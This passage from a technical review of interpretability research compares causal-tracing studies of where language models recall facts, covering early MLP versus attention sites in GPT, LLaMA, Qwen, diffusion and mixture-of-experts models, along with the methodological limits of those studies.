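Dream is weaker evidence on this point because its training started from the weights of Qwen2.5, so it may have inherited its early site. Park and Jo found the strongest effect at the last subject token in two more diffusion models, LLaDA-1.5 and DiffuLLaMA, but neither is an independent case, because LLaDA-1.5 is a further-trained version of LLaDA and DiffuLLaMA started from Llama 2. The argument that the site can arise without left-to-right training therefore depends on LLaDA alone.

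Another converted model, DiffuGPT-m, suggests that reading direction still has some influence. In GPT-2 Medium, the model it was converted from, the effect peaked at the last subject token. After conversion to a diffusion model, the peak was at the first subject token, still in the early layers. Fierro and colleagues found something similar in the encoder of mT5, which also reads in both directions. The last subject token had the largest effect, but the first was only slightly behind, and the early site extended through all the encoder's layers. Reading from left to right may therefore help concentrate recall at the end of the name, even if the early site can form without it.

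### Following a model through training

Developers of open models sometimes publish checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different points in training. Tracing the same facts in each checkpoint could show when the early site forms and whether it moves. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) follows factual recall through the checkpoints of OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but it uses a method called information flow routes rather than tracing. This method identifies the attention heads (parallel units within an attention module) and MLP modules that contributed to each predicted token. The researchers then sorted these components by whether they contribute broadly or only to particular relations or facts.

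*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) looks for knowledge circuits, sets of connected components that together produce an answer, in models that continue training on new facts. It reports that lower MLP layers build a representation of the subject rich in its attributes, while attention heads in middle and deeper layers extract the requested attribute. This division of work resembles the original account.

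Neither method corrupts the subject and then restores individual activations, so the results do not locate an early site to compare with the one in GPT-2 XL. A component can contribute to a prediction even if restoring it alone would not recover the answer.

### Traced layers and assumed layers

The fact-tracing experiments differ so much in design that agreement between them is better evidence about tokens and modules than about layers. The table gives a minimum number of facts where Park and Jo report counts only for facts with a clean probability of at least 10%.

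| Model | Researchers | Facts | Change to the subject | Layers restored together | Early MLP site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | Park and Jo | at least 835 | noise | 10 of 32 | early to middle layers |
| Llama 2 7B | Park and Jo | subset of 1,209 | noise | 10 of 32 | early layers |
| Llama 2 7B | Monea and colleagues | drawn from Fakepedia | end-of-text markers | all 32 | present, depth not measured |
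| GPT-2 Medium | Park and Jo | subset of 1,209 | noise | 10 of 24 | early layers |
| GPT-J | Stolfo and colleagues | 600 pairs | another subject | 1 of 28 | early layers |
| EuroLLM 9B | Fierro and colleagues | 2,332 in English | noise | 5 of 42 | earlier layers |
| XGLM 7.5B | Fierro and colleagues | 1,812 in English | noise | 4 of 32 | none |
| mT5-xl | Fierro and colleagues | 1,543 in English | noise | 3 of 24 | all encoder layers |
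| LLaDA 8B | Park and Jo | at least 548 | noise | 10 of 32 | early to middle layers, weaker |
| Dream 7B | Park and Jo | at least 621 | noise | 10 of 28 | early to middle layers, weaker |

The researchers describe the depth of these sites only in words and plots, whereas Meng and colleagues gave a numbered peak layer for GPT-2 XL. Readers therefore can't calculate a relative depth, and "early" in one paper may overlap with "early to middle" in another.

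Papers on fact editing give exact layer numbers for many recent models, but these can't substitute for tracing results, because researchers can copy the layers to edit from another model or choose them by trial and error. Park and Jo found that the default layers did not transfer reliably between their four main models, so they tried every run of four neighbouring layers on 500 facts and kept the run that gave the best edits.

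Edits worked best at layers 1 to 4 in Llama 3 and at layers 4 to 7 in LLaDA, which has the same depth. Park and Jo's traces put the early site of both models in the early to middle layers, so this difference is not evidence that Llama recalls facts earlier. In DiffuGPT-m, edits worked best at the last subject token, even though the trace peaked at the first.

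## Do Qwen models recall facts through attention instead?

The claim about MLP modules is most disputed for Qwen, a family of open models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, compared seventeen models from four families and concluded that Qwen models recall facts mainly through attention modules in their earliest layers. Their results for the GPT and LLaMA models largely replicate the original finding. Their three tests gave conflicting results for Qwen, so the conclusion about those models depends on how far each test can be trusted.

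### Seventeen models and 100 facts

Choe and colleagues tested five GPT models (the four sizes of GPT-2, and GPT-J), three LLaMA models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. They also tested four distilled models from DeepSeek, which made them by training three Qwen models and one LLaMA model further on text from its larger model R1. These four can show whether such training changes the pattern of recall.

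The experimenters sampled 100 CounterFact prompts with correct predictions. They set the noise to three times the standard deviation of the subject embeddings, as in the original experiment, and focused on the last subject token. They present most results as heatmaps and curves, and give exact effect sizes only for one severing experiment on the four models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. They report no error margins for these effect sizes, so small differences between them mean little.

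### Restoration points to early attention

In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, restoring early-layer MLP outputs had a large effect, as Meng and colleagues had found. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and the distilled model of the same size, restoring early attention outputs also had a large effect.

Choe and colleagues conclude in the main text that early attention contributes more than the MLP modules in Qwen. In the appendix, which covers the other four sizes, they write that both modules contribute in the early layers and that Qwen seems to use them jointly. Under the second description, Qwen would differ much less from GPT-2 XL, because attention would be adding to the early MLP site instead of replacing it.

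DeepSeek's distilled models showed the same patterns as the models they started from. Those based on Qwen had early effects in both the attention and MLP modules, while the one based on LLaMA showed no clear attention effect. DeepSeek's training therefore didn't remove the patterns, which suggests that they come from the original training or the architecture.

In GPT-2 Large, unlike in the smaller and larger GPT models, early attention contributed significantly alongside the MLP modules. This counts against Meng and colleagues' proposal for GPT-J that models with fewer layers concentrate the work of attention in the first few. GPT-2 Large has 36 layers, yet GPT-2 Small, with 12, and GPT-2 Medium, with 24, had no clear attention effect. Qwen-2.5-14B did have one, although it has 48 layers, as many as GPT-2 XL.

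### Severing points to the MLP modules

As with GPT-J, restoration alone can't show whether early attention supplies the fact or only a clean version of the subject. Choe and colleagues also ran the severing test, which can help tell these two possibilities apart.

To choose which layers to sever, they used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income. Here it measures how unevenly a module's effect is spread over the layers:

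G = Σi Σj |xi − xj| / (2L Σi xi)

In this formula, xi is the module's rescaled AIE at layer i, L is the number of layers, and the double sum runs over all pairs of layers. If every layer has the same effect, G is 0. If one layer has all of the effect, G is (L − 1)/L, or 0.96 in a model with 28 layers.

In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled counterpart, the effect of attention was highly concentrated in the fourth layer. In GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, the effects of attention and MLPs were spread more evenly across layers. The wider set of models mostly showed the same difference between families, but GPT-2 Small and GPT-2 Large were exceptions.

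Choe and colleagues take the high Gini coefficient as further evidence that attention plays the key role in Qwen. But the coefficient measures how concentrated the effects are across layers, not how large they are. Suppose that in a four-layer model, attention has effects of 0, 2, 0 and 0 percentage points, and the MLP modules have an effect of 5 points in every layer. Attention then has a Gini coefficient of 0.75 and the MLP modules have one of 0, although the MLP effects add up to ten times as much. The coefficient can show that Qwen's early attention acts within a narrow range of layers, but not that attention matters more than the MLP modules.

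When they severed the layers with the most concentrated effects, the AIE fell by these amounts:

| Model | MLP severed | Attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 83.55% | 8.25% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 83.60% | −0.14% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 89.40% | 10.82% |
| GPT-2 XL | 69.52% | 31.32% |

On this test, Qwen closely resembles LLaMA. Severing attention reduced the AIE most in GPT-2 XL, the model in which Meng and colleagues first found the MLP site. The negative figure for the distilled model means the AIE rose very slightly. Choe and colleagues then extended the test to every layer and to the other thirteen models. Severing the early MLP modules greatly reduced the AIE in all four families. Severing early attention in the Qwen and DeepSeek models reduced it less.

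### Knockout points to attention again

Because restoration and severing gave conflicting results, Choe and colleagues ran a knockout experiment adapted from 2023 work by Mor Geva and others. They set a module's outputs at the last subject token to zero in five neighbouring layers, then repeated this with the five-layer window at different positions in the network.

They measured the objects rate, which is the percentage of the model's 50 most likely output tokens that fit the subject. To find suitable tokens, they retrieved Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject with a keyword search and removed common words and word fragments. An output token counted if it was close enough in meaning to any remaining word, according to Sentence-BERT, a model that converts text into vectors so that meanings can be compared. The similarity threshold was 0.7, so "laptop" matches "computer" (0.71), but "cinema"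 doesn't match "movie" (0.68).

When Choe and colleagues blocked the early MLP modules, the objects rate fell substantially in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled counterpart, it fell substantially when they blocked early attention. They conclude that knockout is the more reliable way to assess attention, and that the two Qwen-based models store a substantial portion of their facts in early attention layers.

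Once the other models are included, the knockout test no longer separates Qwen models from all the rest. Most of the Qwen models depended on early attention, and the distilled LLaMA model depended on early MLP modules, as expected. But LLaMA-3.2-3B also depended on early attention, even though restoration had found no clear attention effect there. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B depended on both kinds of module. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B gave inconsistent results, which the experimenters leave for future work.

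The objects rate also doesn't measure recall of a particular fact. For the Space Needle, "tower" might count as well as "Seattle". A knockout could remove many words related to the subject while leaving the right answer on top, or the reverse. The AIE tracks the probability of one answer, so severing and knockout could disagree partly because they measure different outcomes.

Setting an output to zero can also disrupt the model in ways unrelated to facts. If later layers rely on some constant part of an attention module's output, removing it gives them an input unlike any they received in training. Choe and colleagues only set outputs to zero. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts could reduce this risk, because it would keep the constant part and remove what is specific to the subject.

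### Does attention store the fact or prepare the subject?

Choe and colleagues attribute the weak effect of severing attention to information reaching the token by another route when one is blocked. An MLP module processes each token separately, so it offers no alternative route. On this view, severing did not fully suppress attention, and blocking five whole layers suppressed it more effectively.

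They are right to distrust the attention figures, but probably for a different reason. The other tokens in the name stay noisy, so attention at the restored token receives mostly damaged input whether or not it is frozen. The same problem weakens this half of the test in GPT-J.

The MLP figure is harder to explain away. As in GPT-J, a large loss when the MLP modules are frozen suggests that attention had not already delivered the fact in a usable form. But this holds only if the restored state came from above Qwen's fourth layer, where the effect of attention is concentrated, and Choe and colleagues don't state which layer they used for the 83.55% figure. Freezing MLP modules may also exaggerate the loss, as it may in GPT-J.

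All three results would make sense if early attention in Qwen prepares a representation of the subject and the MLP modules use it to look up the fact. Restoring the attention outputs would help because the MLP modules would again receive a clean representation. Severing the MLP modules would remove most of that benefit. Zeroing early attention would also hurt recall because the MLP modules would not receive the representation they need. If attention stored the facts, restoration and knockout would give the same results, but the large effect of severing the MLP modules would need a separate explanation.

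This account doesn't yet explain why Qwen differs from other models, since every model has to combine the pieces of a long name. The five-layer knockout covers 18% of the layers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, 10% in GPT-2 XL and 31% in LLaMA-3.2-1B. LLaMA lost the largest share of its attention, yet its early MLP modules still stood out, so the width of the knockout isn't the reason. Perhaps Qwen combines the pieces in fewer layers, as the high Gini coefficient suggests, and other models can make up for a blocked layer elsewhere. Or perhaps attention in Qwen does more than combine the pieces.

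### Subjects of a single token

Choe and colleagues tested part of this explanation with single-token subjects, where attention has no pieces to join. They rewrote CounterFact prompts to get 100 sentences with such subjects for which their four main models made the same predictions. GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B still had their largest effects in the early MLP layers, while Qwen-2.5-1.5B and its distilled counterpart still had stronger effects in early attention than the GPT models did.

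They conclude that Qwen's reliance on early attention is intrinsic to the model. The control shows that joining word-pieces can't be the whole explanation. But they repeated only the restoration test, not severing or knockout, so they have no evidence on the disputed question of whether the MLP modules still had to act after attention.

Attention can also pass on the identity of a subject that has only one token, even though there are no separate tokens to combine. Its inputs include the token's own state, so its output at that token carries information about which word it is. Restoring that output in a noisy run gives later layers a clean signal about the subject's identity. A restoration effect would therefore be equally compatible with attention storing the fact and with attention passing on the subject's identity.

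In all four models, restoring values at the word immediately after the subject also had a larger effect when the subject was a single token than when it was longer. Choe and colleagues suggest that knowledge about a longer name builds up over its tokens, and that with a single token the model has to continue building it at the next word. If so, the claim about the last subject token holds best for names of several tokens.

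A more decisive experiment would use the same single-token subjects, restore only early attention, and freeze the MLP modules in the layers above. If the model still recovered the right answer, attention would have supplied the fact. If it didn't, that would be good evidence that the MLP modules retrieve the fact. Experimenters could also patch in the early attention output from a prompt about another subject, such as the Colosseum, and test whether the model names that subject's city only when its MLP modules are not frozen.

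### The first position in the prompt

Another reason for caution about prompts that begin with their subject is that language models tend to direct much of their attention to the first position in the text, whatever token is there. Researchers call this position an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) argues that the sink helps a model avoid mixing too much information between tokens.

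According to *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026), the first token also develops extremely large internal values in nearly all the models tested, regardless of its meaning. A token in first position can attend only to itself, so the early attention modules apply the same linear transformation to it in every prompt. That transformation pushes the token's state in a direction that triggers the large values.

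Which token becomes the sink depends on whether the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, adds a special start token. LLaMA's tokenizer normally puts one before every prompt, but Qwen2.5's doesn't. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* reports that models trained without a start token still form a sink at the first token, though a slightly weaker one. Many CounterFact templates, such as "{} plays the sport of", open with the subject, so in Qwen the noise can fall on the sink, while in LLaMA the start token gets no noise.

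Small changes in Qwen's earliest layers do affect the attention sink. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) shifted hidden states in Qwen2.5 at layer 1, along a chosen direction or against it, and measured attention at layer 2. The share of attention going to the first position was about 2.1 percentage points lower when the shift was along the direction than when it was against it, and it was lower in 48 of 50 prompts. The experiment didn't test factual recall, but it used the same early part of the network where Choe and colleagues found their attention effect.

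When a prompt starts with a single-token subject, that token is both the last subject token and the attention sink. Restoring early attention there could repair the sink as well as the subject, and the answer might improve because attention works normally again throughout the prompt. With longer names, the sink is the first token, and restoring the last one can't repair it. It could still undo some of the harm if the weakened sink had caused attention at the last token to take in more noise from the name's other tokens.

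Two observations count against this as a full explanation. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add a start token by default either, and GPT-2 XL still had its main effect in the MLP modules. The sink also persists when the first token changes. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped Llama 2's start token with the token at position 16, and the strength of the sink at the first position fell only from 0.932 to 0.918. Noise on the first token might therefore leave the sink largely intact, although a noisy embedding is less like normal input than another word is. Putting a few neutral words before the subject would show whether the sink matters, but Choe and colleagues don't report trying this.

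### Architecture doesn't explain the split

Choe and colleagues also looked for a design feature that could account for the difference. They compared seven of their seventeen models, two of which are distilled models with the same dimensions as Qwen-2.5-1.5B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The other five are these:

| Model | MLP width | Attention heads in all layers | Attention type | Vocabulary | Classed as |
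|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 6,400 | 1,200 | multi-head | 50,257 | early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 8,192 | 512 | grouped-query | 128,256 | early MLP |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 14,336 | 1,024 | grouped-query | 128,256 | early MLP |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8,960 | 336 | grouped-query | 151,936 | early attention |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 13,824 | 1,920 | grouped-query | 152,064 | early attention |

MLP width can't be the cause by itself, because both Qwen models have widths between those of the two LLaMA models. The number of attention heads can't explain the difference either, since one Qwen model has the fewest and the other has the most. LLaMA and Qwen both use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share part of their computation to save memory, so it doesn't distinguish them.

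Vocabulary size separates the two groups in this table, with Qwen above 150,000 tokens and the others below 130,000. Choe and colleagues doubt that it causes the difference, because LLaMA's vocabulary is close in size to Qwen's but its results resemble GPT-2's. Their doubt seems reasonable. Every model classed under early attention is a Qwen model or descends from one, so anything else peculiar to the family, such as its training data, would separate the groups equally well. Choe and colleagues suggest that several design choices interact with the training process. Testing that would require models that differ in one feature at a time.

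The last column also simplifies their results. Like the main text, it lists one leading module for each model, but the appendix describes the MLP and attention effects in Qwen as joint. They also class DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B under early attention, even though its knockout results implicated both modules.

### A second group ranks the modules the other way round

Park and Jo traced Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct as part of their comparison with diffusion models. They found an early site at the last subject token, where the effect came mainly from MLP modules, and they describe the early attention effect as secondary. The peak normalised average indirect effect at the early site was between 69% and 77%, depending on the model's confidence, which is about as strong as in Llama 3. They found the same secondary attention effect in Dream, the diffusion model that was initialised from Qwen's weights.

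The two studies differ in several ways that could affect the ranking:

| | Choe and colleagues | Park and Jo |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen models | Qwen2.5 with 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct |
| Facts | 100 from CounterFact | at least 676 of the 1,209 known facts |
| Noise | three standard deviations of the subject embeddings | the same |
| Layers restored together | not stated | 10 of 28 |
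| Measure | AIE | normalised AIE |
| Severing | attention and MLP | none |
| Knockout | attention and MLP, five layers | MLP only, ten layers, in Dream but not in Qwen |
| Knockout score | output tokens that fit the subject | log-probability of the right answer |
| Early attention in Qwen | stronger than MLP, or joint with it | weaker than MLP |

The restoration window, meaning the number of adjacent layers restored together, may matter most. Choe and colleagues describe restoring a module at a specific layer and don't mention a window, although they built on the code of Meng and colleagues, who used ten layers. If they did restore single layers, a strong attention effect in one layer would stand out, while an MLP effect spread over many layers would look weak in each. A ten-layer window would combine the spread-out effect and so favour the MLP modules. This could explain why the two groups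 ranked the modules differently even if they measured the same model behaviour, but not if both used ten layers.

The number of facts could also matter, because individual traces vary a lot and an average over 100 prompts is less certain than one over several hundred. Normalisation is a less likely cause, because it changes only how much each fact counts. It would reverse the ranking only if attention's advantage were greatest for the facts with the largest losses.

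The Instruct model's extra training probably doesn't explain the disagreement either, since DeepSeek's distilled models were also trained extensively and still resembled their base models. Nor does size, because Choe and colleagues included a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters. Their appendix describes joint effects of attention and MLP modules in that model, which is close to what Park and Jo report. The papers conflict most between the headline claim of one and the trace in the other.

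The two groups both found an early attention effect in Qwen and no comparable effect in the LLaMA models they traced with the same procedure. This makes it fairly likely that Qwen differs from LLaMA in this respect, even though the rank of attention within Qwen remains uncertain.

In Dream, a descendant of Qwen, Park and Jo set MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero in windows of ten layers and measured how much the right answer's log-probability fell. The pattern across layers closely matched their trace, with a rank correlation of 0.98, which supports a role for early to middle MLP modules. But they did not run an attention knockout, so they did not measure how much Dream also needs attention or directly test the result that led Choe and colleagues to their conclusion.

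Choe and colleagues recommend that editing methods target attention more than MLP modules in Qwen, but they did not test this. Park and Jo edited facts in Qwen by changing only MLP weights, in layers 7 to 10, using the method from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*. All 500 edits succeeded, compared with 494 of 500 in Llama 3. When the new answers were four tokens long, the success rate was 95% in Qwen and 89% in Llama. Successful edits don't show where recall happens, but these results remove much of the practical reason for editing attention instead.

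### Other traces of Qwen

*The Quantum Sieve Tracer* (2026) used causal tracing to choose a layer for a separate analysis of attention heads. It places the peak effect at layer 7 of 28 in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct (relative depth 0.25) and at layer 9 of 16 in Llama-3.2-1B (0.56). The researchers infer that Qwen retrieves facts earlier, but they also describe layer 7 as the point where the effect rises most steeply, which may not be where it is largest. A peak layer also doesn't show whether attention or the MLPs recall the fact, because attention could have prepared the subject's representation just below that layer or delivered the fact there.

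*Too Late to Recall* (2025) includes Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a version of Qwen that accepts images as well as text. The researchers used attribution patching, which uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of restoring each component, instead of rerunning the model for each one. In all the language models they tested, they found an early site at the subject's tokens, in both MLP and attention modules, and a later site at the end of the prompt. Qwen2.5-VL had the same two sites when a picture replaced the subject's name.

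This result supports a role for early attention in Qwen, but it also makes Qwen look less unusual. These researchers found an effect of early attention at the subject in every model they tested, as Meng and colleagues had in GPT-J and GPT-NeoX. Attribution patching is an approximation, and the size of the effect can differ between models. Still, as the effect turns up in more model families, its presence in Qwen becomes weaker evidence, on its own, that Qwen stores facts somewhere else.

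## Does the site move or widen as models grow?

The early site in a larger model could peak at the same layer number as in a smaller one, or at the same relative depth, which is the peak layer divided by the number of layers. Either could count as recalling facts in the same place. The site could also spread over more layers, wherever it peaks.

In GPT-2 XL, the MLP peak was at layer 17 of 48, a relative depth of 0.35. If the layer number stays fixed across models, the peak would be 21% of the way through an 80-layer model and 71% of the way through a 24-layer model. If the relative depth stays fixed, the peak would be at about layer 28 in the 80-layer model and layer 8 or 9 in the 24-layer model.

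A simple measure of width is the number of layers whose effect is at least half the peak. If the effects in an eight-layer model are 1, 3, 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 and 0 percentage points, the peak is 6 and three layers reach at least 3, so the width is three layers, or 38% of the network.

Larger models don't always have more layers. GPT-NeoX has 13 times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL but four fewer layers, each much larger. Kimi K2, an open model that Moonshot AI released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters and only 61 layers. Comparing GPT-2 XL with GPT-NeoX can hardly show whether the peak stays at a fixed layer number or a fixed relative depth, since the first predicts a peak at layer 17 of GPT-NeoX and the second predicts one between layers 15 and 16.

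### Published peak layers

The table lists left-to-right models in which researchers found an early site by averaging traces over many facts. *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (Schut, Gal and Farquhar, 2025) traced the four largest.

| Model | Parameters | Layers | Location of the peak | Relative depth | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 334 million | 24 | early layers | not stated | Park and Jo |
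| GPT-2 Large | 774 million | 36 | plotted only | not stated | Meng and colleagues |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 1 billion | 16 | early layers | not stated | Choe and colleagues |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 48 | 17 for MLP outputs, 15 for whole states | 0.35 and 0.31 | Meng and colleagues |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28 | fourth layer, for attention | 0.11 or 0.14 | Choe and colleagues |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | 32 | plotted only | not stated | Sen Sharma and colleagues |
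| GPT-J | 6 billion | 28 | plotted only | not stated | Meng and colleagues |
| Llama 2 7B | 7 billion | 32 | early layers | not stated | Park and Jo |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 7 billion | 28 | early to middle layers | not stated | Park and Jo |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 8 billion | 32 | early to middle layers | not stated | Park and Jo |
| EuroLLM | 9 billion | 42 | earlier layers | not stated | Fierro and colleagues |
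| GPT-NeoX | 20 billion | 44 | plotted only | not stated | Meng and colleagues |
| Gemma-2-27B | 27 billion | 46 | middle layers, for whole states | not stated | Schut and colleagues |
| Aya-23-35B | 35 billion | 40 | middle layers, for whole states | not stated | Schut and colleagues |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 80 | middle layers, for whole states | not stated | Schut and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x22B | 141 billion | 56 | middle layers, for whole states | not stated | Schut and colleagues |

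GPT-2 XL is the only entry whose peak layer for MLP outputs is given as a number. Estimates of the others from heatmaps of ten-layer windows could easily be off by several layers.

Even the numbered peaks are somewhat uncertain, because layers can be counted from zero or from one. Meng et al. and Choe et al. count from zero, so layer 17 is the eighteenth layer of GPT-2 XL. Counting from one instead raises the relative depth by 0.02 in a 48-layer model, but by 0.06 in a 16-layer one. Qwen-2.5-1.5B has two values because its "fourth layer" could be number 3 or number 4.

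The table does rule out a fixed layer number for the early site. LLaMA-3.2-1B has an early MLP site but only 16 layers, so that site can't peak at layer 17. GPT-2 Medium has a layer 17, but it is well past the midpoint, and Park and Jo found the strongest MLP effect in the early layers. Whether the site keeps the same relative depth is an open question, because "early" could describe a peak at 0.15 or 0.35 of the model's depth.

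Differences between model families make this harder to settle. In *The Quantum Sieve Tracer*, the peaks of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B, two models of similar size, are almost a third of the network apart. The later peak in Llama also fits badly with the results of Choe and colleagues, who found the strongest MLP effects in the early layers of the same model. A trend across the whole table could therefore reflect differences in family and method as much as model size.

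### From GPT-2 Medium to GPT-NeoX

Meng and colleagues compared model sizes most directly, tracing GPT-2 Medium, GPT-2 Large and GPT-NeoX with the same method. These models span a 60-fold range in parameter count. In all three, MLP modules at the last subject token had a large effect. The peak layer differed between models, but Meng and colleagues don't report whether it moved in proportion to depth.

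Restoring earlier parts of the name in GPT-NeoX had a negative effect, perhaps because a clean beginning and a noisy ending suggest the wrong name. With "Space" restored and "Needle" still noisy, for example, a model might favour another subject that begins with "Space". Whatever the cause, the useful information in the subject's name was at least as concentrated at the last token in GPT-NeoX as in the smaller models.

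The earlier position of strong attention modules in GPT-NeoX may come from its different architecture rather than its size. Within the GPT-2 family, the role of early attention showed no steady trend with size.

Another difficulty is that a larger model may be more confident about the same facts, which can raise the peak. To see whether confidence also moves the peak, Park and Jo divided each model's facts into thirds by the probability of the right answer in the clean run.

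In Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and their two diffusion counterparts, when the facts were split into thirds by confidence, each third peaked at the same place. Confidence could therefore make the early site look stronger in a larger model, but it probably wouldn't make the site appear to move.

### Why width is hard to compare

A ten-layer restoration window covers 21% of the layers in GPT-2 XL but 62.5% of those in a 16-layer model. Each plotted point combines ten layers, so even a very narrow site looks broad.

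Suppose one layer near the middle of a network produces the entire effect. Ten windows contain that layer, and each of them restores the full effect. The plotted curve stays at its maximum for ten layers and is zero elsewhere, so a one-layer site looks ten layers wide.

If five neighbouring layers contribute equally and their effects add up, the plotted width is again ten. For ten such layers it is 11, and for 20 it is 21. The plotted width is close to the true width only when the site is at least as wide as the window.

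This creates a false trend across models of different depth. Suppose the true site always occupies about a fifth of the layers, with equal effects that add up:

| Layers in the model | True width | Width in the plot | Plotted share of the network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3 | 10 | 63% |
| 28 | 6 | 11 | 39% |
| 48 | 10 | 11 | 23% |
| 80 | 16 | 17 | 21% |

On this plot, recall appears much more concentrated in deeper models, although its true share of the network hardly changes. The apparent width in layers is also misleading, because it barely increases from 16-layer to 48-layer models while the true width more than triples.

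Real effects don't simply add up, as Zhang and Nanda found in GPT-2 XL. That would change the exact widths, but a ten-layer window would still blur the site far more in a 16-layer model than in an 80-layer one.

A smaller window reduces the blur. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), a study of whether traces identify the best layers to edit, uses five layers by default, which is still 31% of a 16-layer model, compared with 10% of GPT-2 XL. Fierro and colleagues scaled the window to 12% of each model's layers, which keeps the blur proportional to model depth. But the number of restored modules then differs between models, so the heights of their peaks are harder to compare.

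Restoring single layers would avoid both problems, but in GPT-2 XL the effects of single modules were generally negligible.

Traces of whole hidden states don't need a window, but their curves can be broad because information persists for many layers after a few layers have produced it. If layer 10 finishes assembling the information about a subject, the states at layers 11, 12 and 13 will contain it too, and restoring any of them may bring the answer back.

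Averaging over facts also broadens the curve if different facts peak at different layers, as they seem to in GPT-2 XL.

If facts vary more in this way in a larger model, the averaged curve will widen even if each fact uses as few layers as before. To detect this, an experimenter would have to measure the width for each fact before averaging, because an averaged trace doesn't show how many layers one fact needs.

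### Traces of models with up to 141 billion parameters

Schut and colleagues asked whether multilingual models store a fact in the same place across languages. They used prompts about capital cities, such as "The capital of Canada is", in English and translated into German, Dutch and French. They added noise to the country's name, restored the hidden state at one token and layer, and averaged the results over country-capital pairs.

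The models were more confident in their correct answers in some languages than in others, so the same noise did not always disrupt those answers enough. Schut and colleagues therefore ensured that the noise lowered each answer's probability below a set threshold.

All four models had two regions with strong effects, one at the country's name in the middle layers and one in later layers. These regions were at similar depths in every language. This is good evidence that an early site persists in models with 27 billion parameters or more, at least for this relation. The description of the first region as "middle" also fits a constant relative depth slightly better than a fixed layer number, since layer 17 would be in the first quarter of Llama-3.1-70B.

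Schut and colleagues restored only whole states, so their traces don't test whether MLP modules dominate at the early site. They suggest that the middle-layer effect may come from identifying the country, and the later effect from recalling its capital. Meng and colleagues instead place the recall at the subject. As with GPT-J, restoration alone can't separate recognising the subject from recalling the fact.

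The prompts are also a weak test of the claim about the last subject token. Many country names are a single token, so the first and last tokens of the subject are the same. The words "The capital of" also come before the name, so a left-to-right model has already processed the relation when it reaches "Canada". In many CounterFact prompts, the subject comes first, and the model has to process it before the relation appears.

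Llama-3.1-70B uses the most parameters per token of these models. Mixtral-8x22B has more in total, about 141 billion, but uses only about 39 billion per token. These appear to be the largest models with a published averaged trace, though there may be one for a larger model.

The largest open models are much larger than that. Llama 3.1 also has a version with 405 billion parameters and 126 layers, and Kimi K2 has about seven times as many parameters as Mixtral-8x22B. The published traces don't show whether models of that size have an early site, or where it would be.

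### Mixture-of-experts models

Mixtral-8x22B is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has several smaller MLPs, called experts, instead of a single MLP. A router chooses a few experts for each token, so most of the model's parameters are unused at any moment. In such models, a fact could be spread over many layers, over many experts in one layer, or both.

Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, tested whether they could trace the effect of a layer to a single expert. They studied two models:

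| | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 48 | 32 |
| Experts per layer | 128 | 8 |
| Experts used per token | 8 | 2 |
| Selected layer | 44 | 19 |
| Relative depth | 0.92 | 0.59 |
| Gain from restoring the layer's experts | 0.901 | 0.457 |
| Gain from restoring the selected expert | 0.463 | 0.099 |

They added noise to the subject in 256 CounterFact prompts for each model, then restored the combined output of the experts in one layer at a time. Their score was the gap between the logits of the right answer and a chosen wrong answer, so the gains in the table are in logits, not percentage points. They selected a layer and an expert using half of the prompts and measured the gains on the other half.

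Lu and colleagues restored outputs only at the last token of the prompt, so these layers can't be compared with the early site. The peak at layer 44 of Qwen3 shows that experts in a very late layer can influence the prediction at the token where the model makes it. It doesn't show that a larger Qwen model recalls facts near the end of the network. The experiment also can't show which kind of module dominates the late site, because Lu and colleagues didn't restore attention outputs.

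For Mixtral, even the selected layer, 19, is approximate. On the second half of the prompts, restoring layer 21 gave a slightly larger gain (0.496) than restoring layer 19 (0.457), so Lu and colleagues describe layer 19 as part of a broader band.

The results for single experts differed more clearly. In Qwen3, one expert accounted for 51.4% of the mean gain from restoring the whole layer. Restoring this expert helped more than restoring the others the router chose for the same prompts. When Lu and colleagues instead used its output from a prompt about a different fact, the benefit disappeared, so its output carried something specific to the prompt.

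In Mixtral, the selected expert helped less on average than the other active expert. The pair the router chose did better than other pairs, which suggests that the useful contribution was divided between the two experts.

This result is the opposite of what one might expect, since Qwen3 divides the work among eight experts and Mixtral among only two. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's 128 smaller experts may each specialise more narrowly, but note that the models differ in too many ways to test this. Restoring the Qwen3 expert never made the right answer the model's top prediction. They caution that their results don't identify where either model stores a fact.

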